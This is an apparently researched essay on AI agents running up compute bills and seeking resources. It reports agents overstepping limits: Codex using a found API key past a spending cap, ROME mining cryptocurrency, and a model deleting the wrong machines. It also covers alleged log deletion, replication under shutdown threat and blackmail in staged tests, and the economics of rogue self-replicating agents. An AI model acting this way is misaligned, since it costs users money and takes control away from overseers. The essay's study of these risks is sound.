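The agent later submitted a registration request of its own. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent had full access to its operator's Amazon account, with no spending limit. It decided it needed five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, plus load balancers to spread the traffic, to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second.

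This plan made little sense. DN42 has about 262,000 addresses in its older range, IPv4, and a small server sending 1,000 probes a second could try one port on each in under five minutes. The newer range, IPv6, has 2¹²⁰ addresses, and a complete scan at 20 gigabits per second would take more than 10²¹ years. A sensible scan would try only the addresses that members use. The community estimated that a server costing $5 a month would have been enough.

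The bill was $6,531.30, and the five servers explain only a small part of it. If each cost $2 an hour, a typical price for that size, they would come to $240 a day. But after errors during deployment, the agent also kept reapplying the template that listed what to create, and each time Amazon created another set. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) attributes most of the bill to these repeats. That is plausible, although charges for outgoing traffic may also have contributed.

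The operator noticed about a day later, when Amazon charged the card. A spending alert might not have come much sooner, because Amazon's billing data can be up to 24 hours old. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. According to Lan Tian's chat logs, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

This is the best documented of the four cases, but Lan Tian watched from outside. The agent's public messages are a good record of what it said it was doing. What happened inside the Amazon account is less certain, and the size of the bill seems to be known only from what the operator said. DN42 members also tried to confuse the agent and use up its context with junk text, so some of its later behaviour was a response to them.

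### 826 tasks from one prompt

The evidence is weakest for the largest bill. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 10 July a user asked Codex to check the interface of one part of a product, using GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort. Codex started 826 child tasks and switched to GPT-5.6 Sol at the ultra setting, without asking the user to confirm either. The work spread to the product's servers, login system, security audits and release. The account had no spending cap or alerts.

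Cross doesn't explain how the user noticed, how long the tasks ran or whether OpenAI collected the money. Neither the user's own report nor a reply from OpenAI seems to be public, so the case is unconfirmed. Cross's article on the DN42 case also mistakes Lan Tian, the witness, for the operator who paid the bill, which is another reason for caution.

According to Cross, a group of 104 child tasks recorded 147.9 billion tokens. Steinberger's estimate for OpenClaw, without fast mode, works out at about $0.50 per million tokens. At that rate, the 104 tasks would cost roughly $74,000, almost all of the estimated total. Either the other 722 tasks used very few tokens or the estimate covers little more than this one group.

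The token count, which comes from counters on the user's machine rather than OpenAI's bill, may also be too high. As users discuss in the forum thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a Codex sub-agent can start with its parent's whole conversation, and a local counter might count that history again for each sub-agent. OpenClaw's roughly one hundred agents used about 20 billion tokens a day. At that rate, the 104 tasks would have taken a week to reach the reported count.

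The number of tasks is easier to believe, because if every agent starts nine others, three layers contain 819 sub-agents. The ultra setting can delegate on its own initiative, so a sub-agent running on it may well start more. A configuration posted in the same thread prohibits Codex from ever using ultra for a sub-agent and prevents sub-agents from starting their own unless the user asks.

The switch to GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to explain. Codex is supposed to run each sub-agent on the model named in its definition, but two users reported that their sub-agents ran on the lead agent's more expensive model instead. In *5.6 Custom agent profile + model selector not functioning*, the user's weekly allowance fell from 100 to 69 per cent within a couple of hours. In *Issue where ChatGPT Codex sub-agents inherit the parent model*, the quota ran out almost immediately. But inheriting the lead agent's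 model would have kept the 826 tasks on GPT-5.5, so something else must have caused the switch.

Cross also reports that the agent deleted most of its own logs, and that about 2,550 older threads survived only as metadata. If the agent did this to hide its work, it would be the most worrying detail in any of the four cases, but such records can also be lost in more ordinary ways. A Semafor journalist lost all of their Codex chats to a software glitch. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex in July 2026 encrypted the instructions that lead agents sent to sub-agents when using GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. Encryption would make the surviving records much harder to interpret, though it wouldn't make files disappear.

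### A broken record and a weekend of coding

In the third case, an accounting agent made more than 15,000 calls to an outside service in under an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted the company's transactions. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes the case, based on a report by Google's security company Mandiant.

Churchill (2026) adds, in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, that an unnamed financial-services company had asked the agent to resolve anomalies in its ledger and had given it permission to read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record. Churchill writes for a consultancy and relies on the same Mandiant report, so this is not independent confirmation.

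The figures imply at least four calls a second at about $3.33 each. At Opus 5.5's list price, $3.33 would pay for reading about 830,000 tokens, which is a lot for one ledger entry but not impossible. In a theft covered by Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), more than 500,000 model calls cost nearly $1 million, or roughly $2 each. Neither account of the accounting case identifies the service the agent was calling or explains how the staff noticed. Mandiant may have seen the bill, but outsiders can't check it.

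In the fourth and smallest case, Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, said he had spent a weekend using Claude to write and debug code remotely. He checked his phone at dinner and found that the session had cost him $1,000 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*).

Mint explained that the account topped up automatically in steps of $1,000. Most of his staff had spending limits and needed approval to exceed them, but he had no limit. He attributed some of the cost to the agent's own mistakes and some to users who encourage it to pursue an idea until it is no longer working on the original task.

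Jenkins was speaking on the record about his own money and has little obvious reason to exaggerate. But $1,000 is also the size of one top-up, so the tokens he used that weekend may have cost somewhat more or less.

### What grew in each case

| Case | Main cause | What grew | Bill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 scan | Oversized servers, created repeatedly | Commissioned compute | $6,531, later $1,894 | About a day |
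| Codex tasks (unconfirmed) | Expansion of the task | Sub-agents' inference | $78,000, estimated | Not reported |
| Accounting | Endless retry | Calls by one agent | About $50,000 | Under an hour |
| Weekend coding | Top-up without fresh approval | The agent's own inference | $1,000 | A weekend |

In the first two cases, the agent ended up directing more machines or agents than it had at the start. In the other two, a single agent mainly used more of a service it was already using. This difference affects what it takes to stop the spending. Stopping the accounting agent would have ended its calls, but the DN42 agent's servers would have kept running without it.

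However, a single agent can run up a bill faster than a growing collection of servers if it repeats a costly action quickly enough. The accounting agent spent about $50,000 in less than an hour, while the DN42 agent averaged about $270 an hour.

The causes also overlap. The DN42 and accounting agents had much the same fault, since both responded to an error by trying again. Each of the DN42 agent's retries left servers behind, which added to the resources it directed. Lack of approval contributed to every case, and a firm spending cap would have reduced all four bills. Jenkins's top-up setting increased the money available to his agent, but in steps he had agreed to in advance.

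The DN42, accounting and weekend cases are overuse rather than taking, because the agents had legitimate access and no stated limit to break. The Codex case is less clear because OpenAI's Model Spec requires explicit authorisation before a model starts sub-agents, and nothing in Cross's account suggests the user gave any.

### Did the agents want more computing?

All four bills could have come from agents that pursued their tasks badly, without any wish for resources. The DN42 agent rented its servers for the scan and described its plan in a request that any member could read. The accounting agent gained nothing from its calls that it could use later, and Jenkins's agent spent its tokens on his code. Even the extra work in the Codex case was for the user's product.

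An agent that sought computing for its own sake would be more likely to acquire resources its task didn't need, keep them after the task ended, or hide them. The only such sign in the four cases is the alleged deletion of logs.

Agents also make the opposite mistake of using too little computing. Four agents in Singularity-Bench left most of their GPU-hours unused, which would be unlikely if they tended to seek computing regardless of the task. It seems more likely that agents misjudge how much a task needs, and that the public mostly hears about the errors that produce large bills.

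A fifth case is harder to dismiss as poor judgement. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a user who had told Codex to keep going until a job was done. When the session reached the user's subscription limit, Codex found an API key in the settings file of the app it was working on, wrote a program that used the key to buy model calls, and continued.

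On 19 July, the program made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. Automatic top-ups charged the user's card three times, and the July bill reached $812.47 despite a configured limit of $600. Codex's request log didn't show the requests because separate programs had made them. The user found them on the billing dashboard and had a billing export to support the report, which is better evidence than exists for the $78,000 case.

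This is much closer to taking, because the agent used the key to get past a limit on its own work. The user had left the key where the agent could read it, but had provided it for the app. The agent was apparently still trying to finish the job. An agent therefore doesn't need to value computing for its own sake to acquire more of it, and an instruction to finish, an obstacle and a working credential may be enough.

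Semafor's *The man who is paying to see the future* reports that the entrepreneur Bill Nguyen received a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card that he hadn't ordered. He believed that his AI assistant had ordered it. He had asked the assistant to act as him and had given it wide authority. The article doesn't establish whether the assistant placed the order, or why. If it did, it might have bought the machine for one of his projects, to run more models, or because of a misunderstanding.

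### How common are these bills?

We know about these cases because somebody wrote a blog post, gave an interview or chose an example for a report on the risks of AI, so they are weak evidence of how often agents overspend. Amplifying's *OpenAI Codex* puts the number of weekly Codex users at more than 5 million in June 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that by May, 80.6 per cent of individual users had made a request that would take a person more than half an hour.

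If one in every 100,000 of those 5 million users had a serious overspend each week, there would be 50 cases a week from Codex alone, and the press would probably miss nearly all of them. The true rate could also be far lower, and there are too few published cases to tell. Smaller losses are even less likely to become public. When the Semafor journalist's own Codex agent got stuck reviewing the same data and cost just under $500, the journalist could report it in a newsletter, but most people who lose that much can't.

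Thieves, rather than agents, run up some unexpected bills. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month but was charged $14,000 in one day after thieves stole its keys and used them to run Claude. Help Net Security reports thefts that led to bills as high as $1 million. Users also dispute some charges. In *Codex using credits and charging undue payments*, one user says that Codex consumed credits without receiving any prompts, and that automatic billing charged the card until the user switched it off.

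A provider's bill can look the same whether a thief, a faulty meter or an agent caused the charges. To find the cause, an investigator has to compare the charges with a record of what the agent did. The user in the $453 case could trace the charges to a program the agent had written, but most of the records needed to do this in the $78,000 case are reportedly gone.

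## Do agents seek resources that nobody asked them to get?

The Codex agent that bought $453 of model calls with a key it had found was apparently trying to finish a job. Some theorists expect capable agents to gather computing and money even when nobody has mentioned either. They argue that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to do so. If they are right, clearer instructions would prevent only some of the unwanted spending, because having any such goal would still give the agent a reason to spend.

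### Why almost any goal might favour more resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example is a chess-playing robot. It can't win games while switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to get more machines, because it plays better with more computing and its goal doesn't include the interests of the people who own them. Omohundro concluded that without special precautions, such a robot would try to break into other computers and copy itself.

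The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some intermediate aims help achieve a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. These aims include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Philosophers call his claim instrumental convergence because agents with different ends converge on the same means, or instruments.

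The argument that agents will seek extra resources applies only when an agent plans towards an outcome, its goal doesn't rule out taking extra resources, and having them would improve its chances by enough to justify the cost and the risk of getting caught. Whether the last condition holds depends on the job. A second computer would hardly help an agent print a file, but more GPUs would nearly always help it train the best possible language model. Most jobs that people give to agents fall somewhere in between.

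### What the theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *s* is the agent's current position and *R* is a goal, which gives every position a score. *V** is the highest total score the agent can collect from *s* onwards, with later scores discounted at each step by a factor γ, between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts the score for the current position, which the agent can no longer change, and averages the rest over goals. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single score.

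Suppose an agent can either accept being switched off, which leads to one permanent outcome, or keep a rented server, which lets it choose among three permanent outcomes. Each outcome's score is a random number between 0 and 1. On average, the single outcome scores 1/2 and the best of the three scores 3/4. These averages are also the POWER values of the two positions here, because the discounting cancels out.

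The theorems don't require random scores. Any four different scores can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders, and in 18 of them the highest score goes to one of the three outcomes that need the server. An agent that cares enough about the long run will therefore keep the server for three quarters of these goals. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that when one choice leads to a larger set of final outcomes than another, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, the larger set is at least as good for most reorderings of any goal.

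The proofs assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite world that it knows completely. They also count goals by shuffling the ranking of outcomes, which developers don't do when they train a model. Being switched off ranks first in 6 of the 24 orders, and "finish the task and then stop" could be one of those goals. The theorem gives no reason to think training would avoid that goal.

Power in this sense also differs from the amount of computing an agent directs. An agent with $200 can choose among many servers but loses most of those choices once it spends the money on one. The theorems therefore give a clearer reason to expect agents to hold money and access than to run large jobs.

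Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the results don't require an optimal agent. Similar results hold for any decision procedure that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing its settings, as long as most settings count equally. In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár proved that an agent whose goal fits the rewards it received in training would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their proof assumes that training gives the agent a goal, which is disputed.

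### Objections from philosophers

J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined an agent with randomly chosen desires and asked which choices would tend to be rational for it. He found a tendency towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or leave more options for later. He found no such tendency towards the other items on the list, which include resources. He thinks these tendencies only weakly support Bostrom's fears about superintelligent machines.

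A defender of Bostrom can answer that money and computing are valuable largely because they leave more options open, so Gallow's third tendency often covers them. Real agents also don't have random desires, because companies train them for long, difficult tasks, where extra computing is more useful than for an average goal. But companies also train agents to follow instructions and respect limits, so trained desires could make agents either more or less likely to seek resources than random desires would.

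David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems used to argue that AI agents are likely to seek power and disempower humanity do not establish that conclusion. Keeping a few options open is certainly very different from taking control from people. This objection matters less for the narrower question of whether an agent would rent a server that nobody asked for. An agent could do that often without threatening anyone's control, and a company would still want to know.

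The dispute is mainly about what kind of system training produces. If training produces an agent that compares distant outcomes and picks the best, the theorists have identified a real pressure to seek resources, but their theorems don't apply if it produces a collection of habits that mostly fit the training tasks.

### How training could reward spending without a lasting goal

A habit can also lead an agent to use more computing. Suppose a model in reinforcement learning can ask for 8 extra GPU-hours on each task. It succeeds 60 per cent of the time if it asks and 50 per cent if it doesn't, and each success earns a reward of 1. Let *p* be the probability that it asks, and θ the number in the model that sets this probability (the log-odds of *p*). The simplest form of reinforcement learning then changes θ, on average, in proportion to

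$$p(1-p)\,(q_1 - q_0 - \lambda c)$$

where *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the success rates with and without the extra GPU-hours, *c* is the number of extra GPU-hours, and λ is the amount of reward that the developer deducts for each of them. If the developer deducts nothing, the bracket is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, so the model asks more and more often. If the developer deducts 0.02 per GPU-hour, the bracket is 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, and the model learns to manage without them.

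This calculation doesn't involve a lasting goal. Turner argued more generally in the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that reward strengthens whatever process in the model produced the rewarded behaviour, and that this process need not aim at the reward itself. A model trained this way might ask for GPUs whenever a task looks like its training tasks and not seek them otherwise.

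Training can also reinforce computing use that achieves nothing. When a long task has a single reward at the end, simple training methods reinforce every action in a successful attempt, including pointless ones. This effect mostly averages out over many attempts, but the reward doesn't steadily discourage wasted computing unless the waste lowers the score. Moonshot's early reward for parallel work in Kimi K2.5 directly encouraged extra sub-agents.

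A habit of this kind and a goal of acquiring computing could lead to the same behavior in everyday use, but they should lead to different behavior in unfamiliar situations. An agent with only the habit would probably stop when its usual way of getting computing was blocked or when extra computing no longer helped, whereas an agent with the goal would look for another way to get it. Few of the published incidents include this comparison.

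### Mining on Alibaba's training servers

The case that seems closest to the theorists' prediction involves ROME, an agent model built by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes the case in a short passage about safety data.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by performing huge numbers of calculations. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. When the engineers compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools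 and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the calls that led to the traffic.

The team concluded that the agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining and, in one instance, had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. No prompt had asked for these actions, and the tasks did not require them. If this account is right, the agent took resources without permission, since the team had provided the GPUs for a different purpose.

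The match in timing is good evidence that the agent's tool calls triggered the traffic, but weaker evidence that the model chose to mine. The team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and public code can contain hidden mining programs. If an agent unknowingly ran one, the traffic would also coincide with its tool calls. The model's logs could probably rule this out, but the passage doesn't reproduce any.

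It is also unclear which model was responsible. According to the passage, the behaviour emerged under reinforcement learning, which suggests it was ROME. But the passage opens with the team generating example runs for its training data, and the team used several models for that work, including Anthropic's Claude and a large model from Alibaba's Qwen series. One of those models may have done the mining instead.

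The passage gives no figures for the number of GPUs, the length of the mining or the value of the coins. It also does not identify who received the coins, so it is unclear whether the agent gained anything. A mining program normally sends its proceeds to an address that somebody has entered. The agent gained money it could spend later if it controlled that address, but it gained nothing if it had copied a stranger's address from an example online.

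No outside investigator has published a check of the account. Neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately responded to questions from Axios for its March article, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

Journalists have offered different explanations. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case with Bostrom's convergent goals. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* described the mining as a way to get a higher reward in training, but said that the trigger was unclear and that ROME might have learned about mining from its training data. The team's own phrase, "instrumental side effects", could mean either steps towards a goal or by-products. The passage gives no evidence that mining raised the agent's reward, and it is hard to see how cryptocurrency would have helped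 with a programming task.

Afterwards, the team wrote tasks with hidden security hazards and collected examples of agents completing them safely, to use in later training. That training may well reduce the behaviour, but it won't show what caused it.

### A test in which copying keeps the service running

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has studied self-replication in a controlled setting. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy must include the model's parameters, the application code and the software they run on.

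Version 1.5 of the report, from February 2026, adds a scenario with a persistent threat of termination. The agent works in a cluster run by Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing services across many machines, and must keep a service available. An automated process periodically shrinks the deployed services to reclaim resources. Often the agent can keep the service up only by starting a new, independent deployment elsewhere in the cluster. The scenario tests whether it will do so without being told to copy anything.

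The set-up strongly encourages copying, because the agent's job is to prevent interruptions, something keeps causing them, and a copy would solve the problem. An operator who cared only about availability might want the agent to make one. The agent could still be overstepping, because someone had presumably decided to reclaim those resources, and a careful engineer would ask before working around that decision. The scenario is therefore a better test of how an agent handles two conflicting instructions from its operators than of whether it wants to survive.

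In the laboratory's earlier scenario, which was closer to routine work, agents had to balance the load on a model service and could add copies when requests surged. According to Liu and colleagues, larger models in the same family carried a higher risk of replication, and models with explicit reasoning tended to be more restrained. Some families added far too many copies, while others kept to their limits. Highly capable models of similar ability ranged from no unsafe replication to uncontrolled scaling.

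That last result is evidence against a strong version of the instrumental argument, in which capability alone leads agents to acquire more resources, because equally capable models behaved differently. The differences suggest that training has a large influence and that a developer can build a capable model that stays within its limits.

In variations on the earlier scenario, however, scarce resources discouraged some models from replicating, but a threat of shutdown could make them intend to replicate again, even though the instructions prohibited it. Of the results in this report, this one most resembles an agent trying to preserve itself, but shutting down the agent's service would also have ended its assigned job. To separate the two explanations, researchers could also threaten to shut down a service that runs a different model, and compare how agents respond. If agents copied both services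 equally often, the duty to keep a service running would be enough to explain the behavior. Self-preservation would become more plausible if they made more effort to copy their own.

### Breaches during ordinary work

Other cases come from agents that were doing their assigned jobs. In a simple case from Zhou and colleagues, an agent tested its coding harness on forbidden models. The task limited development to five million tokens of chat with the models provided, so calling other models gave the agent inference that the researchers hadn't granted. The agent was probably trying to improve the harness, which would be graded with three different models.

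Zhou and colleagues mention this informal run at the end of a study of cheating. The rest of the study examines what an agent could do if told to cheat. They had three models devise ways to gain an unfair advantage, such as obtaining forbidden training data from a hosted model, and then instructed another model to carry them out. In the informal run, the agent broke a resource rule without any such instruction.

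In its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the absolute rates remained low. In one internal case, recounted by the software vendor Hyrax (2026), a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. It couldn't find those names, so it deleted 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking.

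This was a serious error, but it left the agent with fewer machines to use. It is evidence that a model may stretch its permissions, not that it prefers more computing, though stretching permissions could also lead it to spend too much or use someone else's key. The system card, as quoted in Hyrax, attributes the error to "overeagerness to complete the task" and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. That explanation also fits the $453 bill.

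In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood Research helped to investigate the incident independently.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examines patterns across 22 reported incidents in which agents exceeded their scope. In six, the agent couldn't have completed the task within its limits. In 13, the agent carried on when it could have stopped, and in five, whether it stopped wasn't reported. In 20, something in the environment allowed the forbidden action to take effect.

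Bouke also offers a model of why persistence is dangerous. On each attempt, let *e* be the chance that the agent does something out of scope and succeeds, *g* the chance that it stops safely, and *d* the chance that a monitor stops it. If the task is impossible within its limits, the number of attempts is unlimited and the chances stay constant, the probability of an eventual breach is

$$\frac{e}{e+g+d}$$

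If an unmonitored agent has a 2 per cent chance of breaking its limits and a 2 per cent chance of stopping on each attempt, it will eventually break its limits half the time. If its chance of stopping rises to 18 per cent, that figure falls to 10 per cent, even though its chance of breaking them on any given attempt is still 2 per cent. An agent can therefore end up with forbidden resources just by continuing to try, provided that some of its attempts involve getting more resources.

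Experiments support this explanation for some kinds of rule-breaking. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, which gives agents programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so they can pass only by cheating. Giving agents an option to abort lowered the cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent. In a second study of 1,800 runs, agents caused forbidden outside effects only when the rules were weakened and they had an opportunity. Neither experiment measured whether agents seek computing resources, but they suggest that many breaches depend on the situation and that an acceptable way to give up prevents many of them.

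*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reaches a similar view through criminology. It applies Robert Merton's 1938 theory that people under pressure to reach a goal tend to invent another route when the legitimate one is blocked. Lemieux and Abouzeid find that agents did this in three groups of incidents. They also warn that evidence about what an agent did is separate from evidence about why it did it. Their 18 incidents are all ones that somebody noticed and chose to disclose, so the sample can't show how often agents facing the same obstacles stop instead.

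### For the task or for the agent itself?

An agent can seek computing resources to complete its task or to keep itself running. These motives are hard to tell apart during the task, because the agent has to keep running to finish it. They are easier to tell apart once the task ends, because an agent that wants to keep itself running would try to keep resources the task no longer requires.

The published evidence supports only the first kind. Agents have used keys and models that nobody had cleared them to use, and the extra inference was clearly useful for the task. These few cases support only the conclusion that some agents will take computing resources that are within reach and help with a task. ROME's mining fits neither kind well, since it didn't help with the task and there is no sign that it would have kept the agent running.

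The evidence for the second kind comes from staged scenarios. Besides the shutdown threats in the Shanghai experiments, Lemieux and Abouzeid cite a 2025 study of 16 models in simulated companies, some of which resorted to blackmail or leaked information when they faced replacement. That is some reason to take self-preservation seriously, but the scenarios were written to put the models under pressure, and blackmail isn't a way of getting computing resources. No documented case shows an agent outside a test acquiring computers to keep itself running.

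Agents have also passed up available resources. When Zhou and colleagues merely allowed sub-agents, neither of the two agents tested started any. When they ran Opus 5.5 on the same task at four lower levels of reasoning effort, it ended every session early, after 3.8, 7.2, 9.4 and 10.9 of its 12 hours, although its instructions were to use the whole budget. Ending a session also ended the agent's own run, which an agent with a strong drive to continue would be unlikely to do.

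However, these results are weak evidence about other settings. GPT-6.1 Sol's restraint in the sub-agent test may come from specific training or instructions, and may not carry over to renting servers or using an access key it comes across. Singularity-Bench sessions last at most 12 hours, and the agents have no money or lasting account to keep anything afterwards. A more direct test would give an agent a funded cloud account and a task it could finish early, then record whether it shut down its servers or kept them running.

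## Could an agent earn enough to pay for its own running and growth?

An agent that kept its servers after finishing a task would still need money to run them. If it could earn more than that and spend the surplus on more computing, its growth would no longer depend on what a person had granted it. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, calls this *rogue replication*, in which AI systems evade shutdown while acquiring and maintaining the resources they need to operate independently of people. METR treats it as one of two developments that could come before an AI takeover, along with AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold.

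In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) say that to keep itself running and grow, an agent has to make money, acquire computing, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt when circumstances or security measures change. An agent that can do only some of these is much easier to stop. If it earns money but can't copy itself, closing one account may be enough.

In 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours 40 minutes. An aggressive extrapolation raised that task length to 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought agents on this trend were very unlikely to manage rogue replication, because they would have to work reliably while police and fraud teams tried to catch them. It had also found that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve hour-long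 programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

The estimate covered only six months, which have now passed, and METR warned that a sudden jump in ability would invalidate it. The estimate was also based on how unreliable agents were at the time, rather than on an obstacle that would stop a more reliable agent.

### A business that copies itself

Qu and colleagues describe a possible design for a *self-sovereign agent*, which pays for and extends its own operation without human involvement. The design combines an economic loop and a replication loop.

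In the economic loop, the agent sells work online, receives the money in a cryptocurrency wallet and uses it to pay its bills. Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The left side is expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs on the right are inference, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Failed attempts can be expensive. The accounting agent's repeated calls, for example, cost about $50,000 in under an hour.

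The replication loop begins when the agent has saved enough money to run another copy. It rents a server, transfers its code, memory and keys, and starts a second agent that can also earn money and copy itself. Losing any one server then matters little, and the group survives as long as new copies start faster than providers and authorities shut old ones down.

Ways of making money also stop working as platforms change their rules and competitors arrive. Qu and colleagues therefore add a process in which the agent monitors its profits, tests changes to its own code and reverses those that fail. They acknowledge that this is still unreliable, because an agent that modifies itself can lose abilities.

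A developer has to launch the first copy and may want a share of the profits. Qu and colleagues consider three arrangements: each copy keeps its own money, all copies share a wallet with the developer, or each copy pays the developer a kind of tax. They expect the shared wallet and the tax to appear sooner because both reward the developer. A shared wallet also lets the developer stop the growth by withdrawing the money, so an early version might look more like an automated business than a rogue AI.

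### When a surplus turns into growth

The two loops are connected, because the surplus from one pays for the other. Suppose each copy earns *r* dollars an hour and costs *c* dollars an hour to run, and a new copy costs *s* dollars to set up. A group of *N* copies then has a surplus of *N*(*r* − *c*) an hour. If the copies spend all of it on new ones, their number grows at the rate

$$g = \frac{r-c}{s}$$

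and doubles in

$$T = \frac{s \ln 2}{r-c}$$

For example, with invented values of $3 for *r*, $2 for *c* and $50 for *s*, the number of copies grows by 2 per cent an hour and doubles in about 35 hours. At this rate, one copy would become about 29 in a week and 1.8 million in 30 days. These figures assume that many copies pool their money. A lone copy would need 50 hours to accumulate the $50 needed to start another.

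The result is very sensitive to the numbers, as these changes to the example show.

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| The developer takes half the surplus | Doubles in 69 hours |
| Only one set-up attempt in four works, and failures cost the full $50 | Doubles in about 6 days |
| Copies last 40 hours on average before someone closes them | Halves in about 6 days |
| Income falls to $1.50 an hour | Each copy loses 50 cents an hour |

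In the last case, a copy with $50 in reserve runs out of money after 100 hours, and adding copies increases the losses. In the closure case, every copy still earns more than it costs to run, but it takes 50 hours to earn back its set-up cost. If the average copy lasts only 40 hours, the group can't earn enough to replace the copies it loses. Covering its running costs is therefore not enough for an agent to grow.

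Growth can also stop because the copies compete with one another. Suppose they all do the same kind of work, and customers will spend at most $300 an hour on it. The first 100 copies can earn $3 an hour each. With 120 copies, the average falls to $2.50, and with 150 it reaches the running cost of $2 and growth stops. Starting from one copy, the group reaches 100 in less than ten days, and then its growth slows. To keep growing, the agents would have to find new kinds of work as fast as they used up demand for the old ones.

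### A fleet that buys its own servers

A student project shows that the copying doesn't need a language model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes ordinary software that runs on a rented server, shares freely licensed videos and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours, the software decides what to do. If the server has less than two days of paid time left, it sends its money to the richest server in the fleet and lets the rental expire. With less than 30 days left, it buys more time. It starts a child copy if it would still have enough money afterwards to run for about 90 days. It pays for the child's server and gives the child 40 per cent of the remaining Bitcoin.

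Dogariu and Pouwelse ran this code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and of SporeStack, a market that sells servers for Bitcoin. With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it kept between 40 and 80 servers running over 510 days, as 268 servers started and 190 expired. The experiment is good evidence that software can manage the purchases and the copying, but it didn't test whether customers would pay for the service, because the researchers supplied the income.

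The fleet is also not fully independent, because every server checks a public code repository once a minute and installs any new version it finds. Anyone who controls the repository can therefore change or stop the whole fleet. Dogariu and Pouwelse say a production version would need protection against malicious updates, and a system for users to vote on changes is under development.

One part of the experiment tested evolution. Each child server inherited its parent's level of caution with a small random change, and more cautious servers kept more money in reserve before reproducing. Servers with little caution reproduced faster when money was plentiful, and their descendants became more common. The researchers had expected caution to help servers survive when income paused, but they did not see that advantage. Grey and Segerie worry that similar selection among AI agents would favour copies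 that evade detection and make money efficiently. The experiment varied only one trait, but it shows how selection can favour rapid growth even when no member of the population has growth as a goal.

### What agents have actually earned

The largest incomes come from simulations. In Singularity-Bench, Opus 5.5's serving engine earned $11.52 per GPU-hour, far more than the cost of renting a GPU, which is about $3 an hour, but Opus 5.5 never had to find a customer. In a real market, other companies could offer the same open-weight model, and competition would push the price down towards the cost of running it.

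The Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark, comes closer to ordinary paid work by testing agents on freelance projects such as animation, game development and architectural design. Qu and colleagues report that even leading agents completed about 2.5 per cent of the projects to a professional standard. Newer models would probably do better. The low score also reflects how varied freelance work is, and an agent that specialised in programming might have found more work it could do.

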